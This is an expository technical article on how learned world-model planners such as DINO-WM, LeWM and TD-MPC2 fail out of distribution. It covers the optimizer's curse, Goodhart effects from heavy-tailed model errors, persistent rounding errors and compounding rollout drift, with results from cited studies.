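# Out-of-distribution behaviour of learned planners that optimise a fixed reward

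## What a learned planner is and what counts as unfamiliar

A learned planner is a control system that chooses actions by searching through the predictions of a trained model. A network predicts what an action will do, a rule scores the predicted result, and a search procedure looks for the actions with the best score. The network learns from recorded data, so its predictions are most reliable in situations like the recorded ones. The search has no built-in restriction to those situations and keeps whichever proposed actions score best. If the network or the scoring rule is wrong about those actions, their scores will not match the real results.

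Control engineers were already planning with predictive models in the 1960s and 1970s, using equations and hand-built simulators. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and presents a software platform for testing such systems. Neural networks now learn the predictive model from raw data, often video. Such a network is called a dynamics model or world model.

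### A robot, a door and a goal image

In Wall, a simulated task from *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a robot starts in one of two rooms separated by a wall with a door. A picture of the robot standing in the other room specifies its task.

The *state* is the full physical situation, here the positions of the robot, the wall and the door. The software receives only an *observation*, in this case a colour image. A network called an encoder turns the image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that should keep what matters for prediction and drop the rest. The DINO-WM model uses DINOv2, an existing image network, as its encoder and describes each of 196 patches of the image with 384 numbers. LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), trains its own encoder and describes the whole image with 192 numbers. An *action* is one command to the robot, in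 this task a small step in some direction.

The *dynamics model* $f$ takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. Training runs through recorded triples of observation, action and next observation, and adjusts $f$ to shrink the error

$$\| f(\mathrm{enc}(o_t), a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \|^2 .$$

Zhou and colleagues recorded 1,920 trajectories of 50 steps each for the Wall task, with the robot moving at random. The data contain no rewards or other labels that mark one outcome as better than another. Both models predict only every fifth frame on tasks of this kind, so one prediction covers a block of five actions.

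In a *rollout*, the model predicts a latent state, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats. The number of predicted steps is the *horizon*, $H$. With a horizon of 5, a plan spans 25 actions. Errors accumulate over the rollout, which is one reason horizons stay short.

A *reward* is a number that scores a state, or a state together with an action. A *cost* is a reward with the sign reversed, so low is good. Many planners add up the rewards along a rollout, usually shrinking the later ones by a discount factor. The door task needs less than that. The encoder turns the goal image into a latent state $z_g$, and the cost is the squared distance between $z_g$ and the last latent state of the rollout. The planning problem is then

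$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_H} \|\hat z_{H+1} - z_g\|^2, \qquad \hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = f(\hat z_t, a_t),$$

where each $a_t$ is one block of actions. In words: find the actions whose predicted end looks most like the goal picture. After the first image, nothing in the formula touches the real room. The number it produces for a plan is the *predicted cost*. If the robot executes the plan and the encoder processes the image that really results, the same distance gives the *true cost*.

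### One round of search

The *planner* is any procedure that solves this problem, at least approximately. If each action is two numbers, 25 actions require choosing 50 numbers, which is far too many to try every combination. The usual choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM). Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran it on the released DINO-WM and LeWM models with the following settings.

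1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution over the 50 numbers. In the first round the distribution typically has mean zero and spread one, so the candidates are random jitter.
2. Roll out each candidate through the dynamics model, starting from the latent state of the current image.
3. Measure the distance from each predicted final latent state to the goal's latent state.
4. Keep the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, called the elites, and discard the other 270.
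5. Refit the distribution to the elites: their average becomes the new mean, and their standard deviation the new spread.

The planner then draws 300 more candidates. In the door task, most of the first candidates will probably wander near the start. A few drift towards the door, the next round samples around those, and if all goes well the distribution gradually tightens around a path into the other room. Thirty rounds require 9,000 candidates and 45,000 predictions before the robot moves. The planner then returns the final mean, which is an average of good candidates and need not be one of them. As Maes and colleagues note in describing LeWM, CEM does not guarantee finding the best plan.

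Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples candidates in the same way but selects more softly. It gives candidate $i$, with cost $C_i$, a weight proportional to $\exp(-(C_i - C_{\min})/\lambda)$, and sets the new mean to the weighted average of the candidates. A low temperature $\lambda$ puts nearly all the weight on the best few candidates, while a high one spreads it more evenly.

Gradient-based planning does without the crowd of candidates. It starts from a single random sequence, computes how the predicted cost would change with each action, and moves every action a little in the direction that lowers the cost:

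$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a_t}.$$

Gradient descent takes one rollout per step instead of hundreds. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) pursue it for its speed, but it has tended to work less well. On Push-T, a task where the planner pushes a T-shaped block to a target, Zhou and colleagues found that gradient descent succeeded on 28% of problems and CEM on 86%.

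All of these planners can use *replanning*, also called model predictive control, in which the robot executes only the first part of a plan, takes a new image, and searches again. On Wall, this raised the success rate of DINO-WM with CEM from 74% to 96%. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) executes a single action before replanning, whereas the LeWM experiments execute all 25.

TD-MPC2 also has a component that the door example lacks. Hansen and colleagues train a *value function*, or critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow from a state. Each rollout covers only a few steps, so the planner adds this estimate at the end to account for later rewards.

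DINO-WM, LeWM and TD-MPC2 search when choosing an action, whereas the Dreamer family of systems uses its world model beforehand to train a *policy*, a network that maps observations straight to actions. The policy practises inside the world model's predictions, and once training ends it acts without the world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how Dreamer 4, trained this way, obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), Dreamer also relies on a value network for rewards beyond the imagined horizon.

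The systems differ more in how they use their models than in the models themselves. Zhou and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an earlier member of the family, on their recorded door data without rewards, then planned with it and solved every Wall problem. Policy learning optimises against the model's predictions during training, while planning does so afresh at every decision.

### Where the reward comes from

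A *fixed reward* is a scoring rule that does not change while the planner uses it. It comes in three forms.

The most familiar kind of reward is hand-written code. For the door task, a programmer could write a rule that returns 1 when the robot is within some distance of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule is exact, but it needs the robot's coordinates, and a planner that predicts latent states doesn't produce them. In TD-MPC2, Hansen and colleagues instead record the rewards from the environment and train a network to predict them from the latent state and the action. So even when the original rule is precise code, the planner may be optimising a learned copy of it.

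A frozen classifier suits goals that are easy for people to recognise but hard to program, such as a tidy table. Someone labels images as success or failure, trains a network to output the probability of success, and freezes it. The planner uses that probability as its reward. The labels cover only the images someone thought to collect, but a search can find images very different from those. For example, Tian and colleagues optimised a mosaic of coloured blocks until an ordinary image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99.

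The reward in the door task is based on distance to a goal. It needs no task-specific code or labels, and a new goal picture defines a new task without any retraining. But the distance is between latent states, which a trained network produces, so this reward is also partly learned. It depends only on where a plan ends, so a route that scrapes along the wall gets the same score as one that goes cleanly through the door if both end in the same place. Agrawal and colleagues use a variant that also scores the intermediate states, but only by how close each one is to the goal.

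### Four things that can be unfamiliar

*Out of distribution*, or unfamiliar, means unlike the data a component was trained on. A planner has several components trained on different data, so it helps to specify what is unfamiliar and to which component.

The actions may be unfamiliar. A planner can propose a larger step than any in the recordings, or ordinary steps in an order that the recordings don't contain. When Maes and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 only on recorded data in their *stable-worldmodel* tests, it solved 12% of Push-T problems, while LeWM solved 94%. They conjecture that TD-MPC2 generated unfamiliar actions that led the predictor to make wrong predictions.

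The states may be unfamiliar. For example, the door may be somewhere it never was in the recordings, so the planner has to use familiar actions in an unfamiliar room. A rollout can also reach unfamiliar latent states by itself. Agrawal and colleagues describe how the search proposes unusual action sequences that push the rollout into regions of latent space that training rarely or never covered, where the predictions have large errors. These latent states may not correspond to any arrangement of the real room.

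Observations can be unfamiliar even when the physical situation is ordinary. Repainting the floor does not change the physics of the robot's motion, but it gives the encoder images unlike those it was trained on. In another of the *stable-worldmodel* tests on Push-T, changing the background colour cut LeWM's success rate from 50.8% to 6%.

Finally, an input can be unfamiliar to a learned reward or value function. A success classifier has its own training set, perhaps a few thousand labelled photographs, so a state that is common in the dynamics model's training data may be new to the classifier. If the classifier or critic was trained on encodings of real images, its inputs during planning also differ in kind from its training data, because they are latent states predicted by the dynamics model.

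An unfamiliar state is not necessarily harmful or hard to handle. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of DINO-WM on many room layouts and tested it with wall and door positions that were not in its training data. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 96% in the single fixed layout. They also trained a model to gather a pile of particles, then tested it with fewer than half the usual number. It did worse than with the usual number but still beat every competing model they tested. They guess that it still worked because each small patch of the image looked normal, though the whole image did not. If that is right, whether something counts as unfamiliar depends on the scale at which the network processes it.

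A learned planner can also fail when its actions and predicted states are familiar. Tian and colleagues examined plans that the model predicted would reach the goal but that failed when executed. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of the planned actions fell outside the range of the training data. For 95% of the failed plans, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image is.

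A planner can also correctly predict an outcome that is familiar but undesirable. If the recordings include a robot crashing into the door frame, a crash is familiar, so a measure of familiarity gives the planner no reason to avoid one.

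## How search picks out the model's mistakes

A candidate plan can get the best score because it is good or because the model overrates it. Write the predicted value of candidate $i$ as

$$U_i = V_i + E_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the value that execution would earn and $E_i$ is the model's error. (For a cost, reverse the signs.) Suppose the errors average zero over all candidates. A candidate drawn at random then has an expected error of zero. The top-scoring candidate does not, because the planner chose it for its large sum, and a large sum usually comes from a large $V_i$ and a large $E_i$ together.

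*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and choose the one with the highest estimate. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision maker expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

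This also happens when the options aren't equally good. If their true values are −1, 0 and 1, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. Smith and Winkler gave that figure in a 2007 correction; the original paper had 0.22.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the general result. Let $b$ be the candidate with the highest true value and $c$ the candidate with the highest predicted value. Then

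$$U_c - V_c \;\ge\; U_c - V_b \;\ge\; U_b - V_b .$$

The first step holds because $V_b \ge V_c$, and the second because $U_c \ge U_b$. The right-hand side is the error on the truly best candidate, which averages zero because the errors don't affect which candidate is truly best. So the error on the chosen candidate averages at least zero.

### An example with 300 candidates

One round of CEM typically scores 300 candidates. Suppose that their true values and errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$. The predicted values are then normal too, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$. The largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution averages

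$$m_n = \int x \, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. For $n = 300$ this comes to about 2.88. With normal variables, the expected true value behind any prediction is a fixed fraction of it, $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2)$. The chosen candidate therefore has

$$\text{expected prediction} = m_n\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}, \qquad \text{expected true value} = m_n\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}} .$$

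The table gives the results for $\sigma_V = 1$. An average candidate is worth zero.

| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted value of the chosen candidate | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 8.2 |

The least accurate model produces the highest prediction and the worst plan. The chosen candidate is still better than an average one in every row. Under these assumptions, searching is always better than picking at random, and searching more helps a little. Using 9,000 independent candidates would raise $m_n$ to about 3.8, and both the prediction and the true value by about a third.

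Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior guess, which in this example means multiplying every prediction by the fraction above. On average, the forecast then no longer overestimates the chosen plan's value. But if the typical error is the same size for every candidate, shrinking doesn't change their order, so the planner still picks the same plan.

Real planners depart from the example in at least two ways. Later rounds of CEM sample around earlier winners, so the candidates become similar in true value while the model's errors may still separate them. In the formula, $\sigma_V$ shrinks and the real share of the predicted advantage shrinks with it. The errors may also depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out the normal case with a covariance $c$ between the two, where the real share becomes

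$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2+2c}.$$

They assume that true values vary more than errors, which keeps this share positive; without that assumption, it can be negative. Suppose the error has standard deviation 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with the true value, so that the model tends to overrate bad plans. The chosen candidate then has a predicted value of about 7.6 but a true value of about −0.5, so picking at random would be better.

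Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, measured the gap between prediction and result in actual planners. On Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the lowest-cost candidate that CEM found with a DINO-WM model failed in 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, its true cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. Counting only failures inflates that gap somewhat. A second comparison gives stronger evidence, because the model ranked the plans in the wrong order. It predicted a cost of 0.58 for plans known to work, whose true cost was zero, but only 0.32 for the plans CEM chose.

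On Push-T, the same researchers found that most failures happened instead because the search missed a good plan. In 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures, the model ranked a known solution above every candidate CEM had tried. The researchers also kept the task the same but made the model less accurate by rounding the numbers in its predictor to 6 bits. This raised the share of failures in which the model ranked a tried candidate at least as high as the known solution from 22% to 80%.

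Overly optimistic predictions can also have other sources. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that executed plans earned about 2 less than predicted at a horizon of ten steps. The gap was nearly the same for gradient-based and sampling planners, and the value function used for the predictions had been trained to give estimates that were biased upward.

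### When errors have heavier tails than true values

Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If a candidate scores 10, and true value and error each have standard deviation 1, a true value above 5 together with an error above 5 is about ten billion times more likely than an error above 10 alone. High scores therefore tend to come from a high true value combined with a large error.

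Now suppose that the probability of an error above $x$ falls only as $1/x^3$. An error above 10 then has a probability of one in a thousand, while a normally distributed true value above 5 has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Nearly every candidate that scores 10 will be an ordinary plan with a very large error. Such an error distribution is called heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

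Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalise this in two theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) They keep only the candidates that score above a threshold $t$, then raise $t$ without limit. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the remaining candidates falls back to the average of all candidates, so the search gains nothing. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without bound.

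When the error and the true value are statistically dependent, heavy-tailed errors can make search harmful, not just useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that under power-law errors the score can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with small true values, and the expected true value falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. This fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the result is.

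There is little evidence on which case applies to learned planners. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, networks that score the text of a language model, and found mostly light tails. A robot's dynamics model is a different kind of network, so its errors may be distributed differently. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which more optimisation becomes harmful. This worry is reasonable where the true value is hard to measure, but in a simulator researchers can execute the candidates and compare their predicted order with the real one.

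### Only errors that change the ranking matter

A planner uses predictions to compare candidates. Adding 5 to every predicted value changes no choice, and neither does doubling them all. How much a planner loses through model error depends on two candidates only, as *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, points out. Since $U_c \ge U_b$,

$$V_b - V_c \le E_c - E_b .$$

The loss is at most the error on the chosen candidate minus the error on the best one. If the two errors are equal, the planner loses nothing, however large they are.

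Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, built a measure of model quality on this idea. They shift and rescale the predicted costs $\hat c_k$ to fit the true costs $c_k$ as closely as possible, and call what remains the decision-relevant residual:

$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\; \max_k \left| a\hat c_k + b - c_k \right| .$$

The true cost of the chosen candidate exceeds the lowest true cost by at most twice this amount. If the best candidate's true cost is lower than the runner-up's by more than that, the planner will pick the best candidate.

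To test the measure, Lu and colleagues trained existing models further in 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. They executed 128 of the planner's candidates from each starting state, so every model chose among the same candidates, whose results were known. Training lowered the prediction error in all 18 cases but improved the choices unevenly. Squared error fell by 23% for both a DINO-WM model on Push-T and a LeWM model on a cube-moving task, but the residual fell by 19% on Push-T and only 3% on the cube task. Training closed 57% of the gap between the model's choices and choices based on true outcomes on Push-T, and 8% on the cube task. Across all 18 cases, reductions in a root-mean-square version of the residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvements in the choices, compared with 0.61 for reductions in squared error.

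*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) found a sharper contrast in a small gridworld where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. Two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but planning succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The first model's errors were in distractors such as a changing colour, while the second's were mostly in features such as the positions of the agent and the key. The design makes the contrast as large as it can be, because the planner never uses the distractors. Errors in the distractors would affect a planner that measures distance between whole latent states.

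For those planners, even an error common to all candidates can change their ranking. If the model shifts every predicted latent state by the same vector $\bar r$, the effect is the same as moving the goal by $-\bar r$, which changes the squared distance to the goal by different amounts for different candidates. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) separated this common part of the error from the part specific to each candidate, in 16 combinations of model and task. The common part was larger in 14 of them. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the candidate-specific part improved the ranking more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. A separate test with LeWM found the opposite on two tasks, so neither part can be safely ignored.

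*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to reality. The paper proves that if the set of policies is large enough, every model has such a pair unless it ranks all the policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof doesn't show how large the resulting loss is, and a given search might never find the reversed pair.

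### Errors that persist from round to round

CEM and MPPI search in rounds, so an error that favours the same actions in every round can steer the whole search towards those actions. If the error changes between rounds, it favours different actions each time and its effects partly cancel.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, tested this by adding rounding errors to working models. They rounded numbers inside the dynamics model to a few bits each, as an engineer might do to reduce the computation needed for planning. With 3 bits, a number can take only eight values. Rounding to the nearest value always gives the same result for the same input, so its errors persist. Random rounding, or dither, can round the same input differently. On a grid of whole numbers, for example, 2.3 becomes 2 with probability 0.7 and 3 with probability 0.3. The individual errors are somewhat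 larger, but they average zero and the software can redraw them at any time.

The main experiments used TD-MPC2 with MPPI on eight Meta-World tasks and on four tasks from DMC, a collection of simulated bodies that must balance or run. They also used DINO-WM with CEM on Push-T, Wall and a maze. For each task, Song and Lee found the largest number of bits at which ordinary rounding lowered the success rate by at least 20 percentage points, or the return by at least 20% on DMC. They also tested one bit more and one bit fewer. They matched every run with a run of the unrounded model that used the same random seeds, and wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data for each stage.

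Ordinary rounding clearly reduced success in 19 of the Meta-World cells, where a cell is one task at one bit width. The table shows the mean loss of success in those 19 cells under each kind of rounding.

| Rounding | Same for all candidates? | How long the random draw lasts | Mean loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| To nearest | Yes | No random draw | 44.6 |
| Random, held for an episode | Yes | One episode | 50.1 |
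| Random, held for a decision | Yes | All rounds of one search | 34.9 |
| Random, separate for each candidate | No | One call to the model | 29.2 |
| Random, shared and redrawn | Yes | One call to the model | 4.0 |
| To nearest, on a grid that shifts at random | Yes | One call to the model | 4.0 |

The four random versions are the key controls because each number's error comes from the same distribution in all of them. They differ only in whether candidates share a draw and when it is redrawn. With a shared draw, holding it for an episode instead of redrawing it raised the loss from 4.0 to 50.1 points. When each candidate had its own draw, the loss was still 29.2 points even with redrawing, because some candidates happened to get favourable errors in each round.

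One-step prediction error, the usual check on a model, would have missed the problem. In a pick-and-place task at 3 bits, ordinary rounding gave a relative one-step error of 0.22 in the latent state, against 0.39 for shared, redrawn rounding, yet it lowered success by 37.8 points, compared with 7.8 for the redrawn version. Ordinary rounding had the same or a smaller one-step error in 37 of the 44 affected cells, which include those of a larger TD-MPC2 model with 317 million parameters. However, Song and Lee noticed afterwards that its error in the predicted *reward* was larger in every affected Meta-World cell. The comparison with ordinary rounding therefore does not match the size of every kind of error, and the case for persistence depends more on the random versions.

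In four tasks chosen to track the errors through the search, ordinary rounding made the average candidate more overrated in the last round than in the first. Redrawing the shared rounding cut this drift to at most 24% of its original size. Holding the draw fixed brought back 70–130% of the original drift in the three TD-MPC2 tasks but almost none on Push-T. Redrawing didn't help with a single round of MPPI, since there was no later round for an error to carry into. With 12 rounds, the damage was 0–11% with redrawn rounding and 43–47% with ordinary rounding.

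An unrounded network also gives the same output for the same input, so the errors it learned in training should persist through a search in the same way, and redrawing the rounding does not correct them.

The remedy removed at least half the damage in all 19 Meta-World cells, in all eight tasks with the larger model, and in four of five DINO-WM cells. The exception was Push-T at 5 bits, where there was little damage to remove. On DMC, it removed at least half the damage in only 5 of 12 cells, and in a walking task at 3 bits it lost 78.9% of the return, compared with 56.9% for ordinary rounding. Song and Lee then proposed that redrawing helps only to the extent that the harmful error is persistent. They tested this on new seeds and found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the persistent share of the error and the damage removed across the 12 TD-MPC2 tasks.

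Several of Song and Lee's other hypotheses failed. They expected the executed plan to show no favourable error, relative to random first-round candidates, once the rounding was redrawn. It still did, because the last round picks a winner using that round's errors, which is the optimiser's curse within a single round. Their measure of this total favourable error predicted damage no better than one-step error did, so they narrowed their claim to the drift. They also expected sharing the draw to help most where many candidates were nearly tied, but found no relationship (a correlation of 0.03).

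The practical case for the method was also mixed. After they carefully tuned the rounding grid, redrawing gave a further benefit in 10 of 19 TD-MPC2 cells and one of three DINO-WM cells. With NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that scales small blocks of numbers separately, ordinary rounding hurt performance on two of 12 tasks, fewer than the three they had predicted. Their low-bit version of TD-MPC2 ran no faster than the same model in BF16, a common 16-bit format.

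## How predicted and real trajectories leave the training data

A rollout feeds the dynamics model its own predictions, so an error at one step distorts the input to the next. The total error can become large even when each one-step prediction is accurate.

### How errors grow over a rollout

Compare a rollout with what would happen if the robot really executed the same actions. Let $\hat z_t$ be the predicted latent state after $t$ steps, $z_t$ the encoding of the image that would really result, and $d_t = \|\hat z_t - z_t\|$ the distance between them. Two assumptions are enough to bound this distance. First, given the correct input $z_t$, the model's next prediction is off by at most $e$. Second, if two inputs are some distance apart, the model's outputs for the same action are at most $L$ times as far apart, so $L$ measures how sensitive the model is to its input. Then

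$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; \underbrace{\|f(\hat z_t,a_t)-f(z_t,a_t)\|}_{\text{old error, passed on}} + \underbrace{\|f(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\|}_{\text{new error}} \;\le\; L\,d_t + e .$$

The rollout starts from a real image, so $d_0 = 0$. The bound is $e$ after one step, $e + Le$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$d_H \;\le\; e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) \;=\; e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) prove this result in *ATLAS*, a paper on training latent states that suit planning. With $e = 0.01$ and $L = 1.3$, the bound is about 0.09 after 5 steps and 6.3 after 20. With $L = 1$, it grows in proportion to the number of steps, reaching 0.2 after 20. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1, because the model shrinks earlier errors at each step.

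The real error is usually smaller than the bound. The derivation assumes that every new error has the maximum size and points in the direction the model stretches most. Actual errors vary in size and partly cancel, and a network may stretch some directions while shrinking others. Latent states also tend to occupy a limited region, so the distance can't grow forever. A bound of 6.3 means that a 20-step rollout could be far off even when the one-step error is small.

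A bigger problem is that $e$ grows as a plan moves away from the training data. Training minimises the average error over recorded transitions, which does not constrain the model's outputs elsewhere. For the bound to hold, $e$ has to cover the states that each candidate plan would really pass through, and $L$ has to hold at the predicted latent states too. Suppose $e$ is 0.01 for the first five steps, then rises to 0.05 when the plan leaves the region the data covers. With $L = 1.3$, the bound after 20 steps is about 13.

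### Predicted drift and real drift

When the search proposes an unusual sequence of actions, the predicted trajectory can leave the training data before the robot moves. The real trajectory leaves the data when the robot executes its actions and reaches a state that the recordings don't cover.

A predicted trajectory can leave the training data when the real one does not, and vice versa. The model may predict only familiar states, with the robot passing cleanly through the door, while the real robot clips the frame and gets stuck in a position that no recording contains. The planner may also evaluate a rollout very unlike the training data, give it a poor score, and execute an ordinary plan instead, in which case the predicted drift does no harm.

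Replanning limits predicted drift. Each new image gives the next rollout a correct starting point and resets $d$ to zero. In the example above, executing one predicted step of each plan instead of five cuts the bound on the error at the next image from 0.09 to 0.01. But the planner chooses that step by comparing predictions over the whole horizon, so errors in later steps still affect the choice.

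But replanning doesn't change the model. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through part of a wall, each new search can plan a path through the same place, and the robot keeps pushing against the wall. Replanning also can't undo some events, such as a cube falling off a table, and it doesn't bring the robot back to states like those in the training data. The new image may be less like the training data than the last one, in which case the encoder and the dynamics model both make larger errors, so the next plan is worse and may lead the robot even further from the data.

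Maes and colleagues observed drift of this kind when they trained TD-MPC2 only on expert recordings of Push-T. In a two-dimensional projection of its latent states, expert trajectories stayed within the region of the training data, while those produced by TD-MPC2's own policy soon left it. When TD-MPC2 collected its own data during training, it did about as well as soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning method, or better, on nine simulated control tasks. Those tasks differ from Push-T, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data collection. But collecting data during training has an advantage here, since any unfamiliar state the system reaches becomes part of the data.

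### Data from one policy and plans from another

The training data contains only transitions caused by the policy that recorded it, which may be a person, an expert program or random motion. An expert at Push-T rarely knocks the block the wrong way, so expert recordings contain little data for predicting what happens when a planner does.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this effect in MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. MuZero's model does not try to predict the next observation. It learns to predict rewards, values and the actions that the search will favour. He and colleagues trained 30 agents each on two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the model's predictions with the exact simulator. For a sequence of $h$ actions,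 the value prediction error is

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right| ,$$

where $r$ is the real reward, $\hat r$ the predicted one and $\gamma$ the discount factor. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would choose.

The model became less accurate the more the evaluated policy differed from the one that had collected the data. This is a problem for planning, which is useful only if it improves on the old policy and therefore has to depart from it.

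Yet MuZero played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. He and colleagues point to a part of the search that keeps it near familiar actions. MuZero searches a tree of possible actions, and at each point explores the action with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a) + c\,\pi(a\,|\,z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)} .$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated value of the action, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $\pi$ is the probability that a learned policy gives it. The search therefore starts with the policy's usual actions, for which the model has the most data. CEM as described for the door task has no such policy term. Part of MuZero's gain from search may also come from its value network, which scores the ends of the rollouts.

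### Planning success under increasing shift

Image-based planners show the same weakness when only the source of the start and goal changes. Maes and colleagues trained several models on expert recordings of Push-T. With starts and goals from expert trajectories, LeWM succeeded on 94% of problems, DINO-WM on 92%, and PLDM, which like LeWM learns its encoder and dynamics model together, on 78%. With starts and goals from trajectories of a random policy, LeWM and PLDM each fell to 50.8% and DINO-WM to 20%. The goal was 25 steps ahead in both cases, and the objects were the same.

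They then altered one feature of the scene at a time, again with random-policy trajectories. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Pusher size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Pusher shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
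| Target position | 32 | 18 | 4 |

Changing the colour of the pusher or the block barely affected DINO-WM, perhaps because its encoder was pretrained on a huge collection of ordinary photographs. But its success rate was already so low that it could not have fallen much. Green backgrounds affected LeWM much less than red or blue ones, and the target in the normal scene is green.

Maes and colleagues also compared prediction error with success on 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift: expert training trajectories, held-out expert trajectories, random-policy trajectories, and random-policy trajectories with every feature of the scene varied. Prediction error rose with the shift, but at every level the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, not the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. The evidence supports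 a weaker claim, that the average error over a trajectory is a poor guide to success. An unfamiliar input can still cause failure through prediction error if the error changes how the planner ranks the candidates.

Fang and colleagues looked at milder differences, between episodes of the same task with an unchanged scene. For each test episode, they measured how far the expert's path lay from its 50 nearest neighbours among 50,000 training states. This distance uses the true physical states, so it is the same for every model. They then split each set of 200 episodes at the median distance into a familiar half and an unfamiliar half. Goals were 50 steps ahead, twice as far as in the tests above. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five sets of episodes. TwoRoom is much like the door example, and Cube is the task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

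| Model | Push-T, familiar / unfamiliar | TwoRoom, familiar / unfamiliar | Cube, familiar / unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 / 42.0 | 74.8 / 41.2 | 55.8 / 40.4 |
| PLDM | 28.8 / 24.2 | 85.6 / 72.4 | 53.8 / 36.2 |
| DINO-WM | 51.0 / 34.4 | 97.8 / 98.2 | 59.4 / 41.6 |
| ATLAS | 54.0 / 47.6 | 87.0 / 61.0 | 58.4 / 43.0 |

The unfamiliar half of the test episodes is rare rather than new, because Fang and colleagues drew the episodes from the whole dataset, including the part used for training. Unfamiliar paths might also be harder for other reasons, such as being longer. But on TwoRoom, DINO-WM attempted the same episodes as LeWM and did equally well on both halves, so the unfamiliar ones there can't be very hard in themselves. A strong encoder seems to compensate for sparse training data on TwoRoom, but not on Push-T or Cube.

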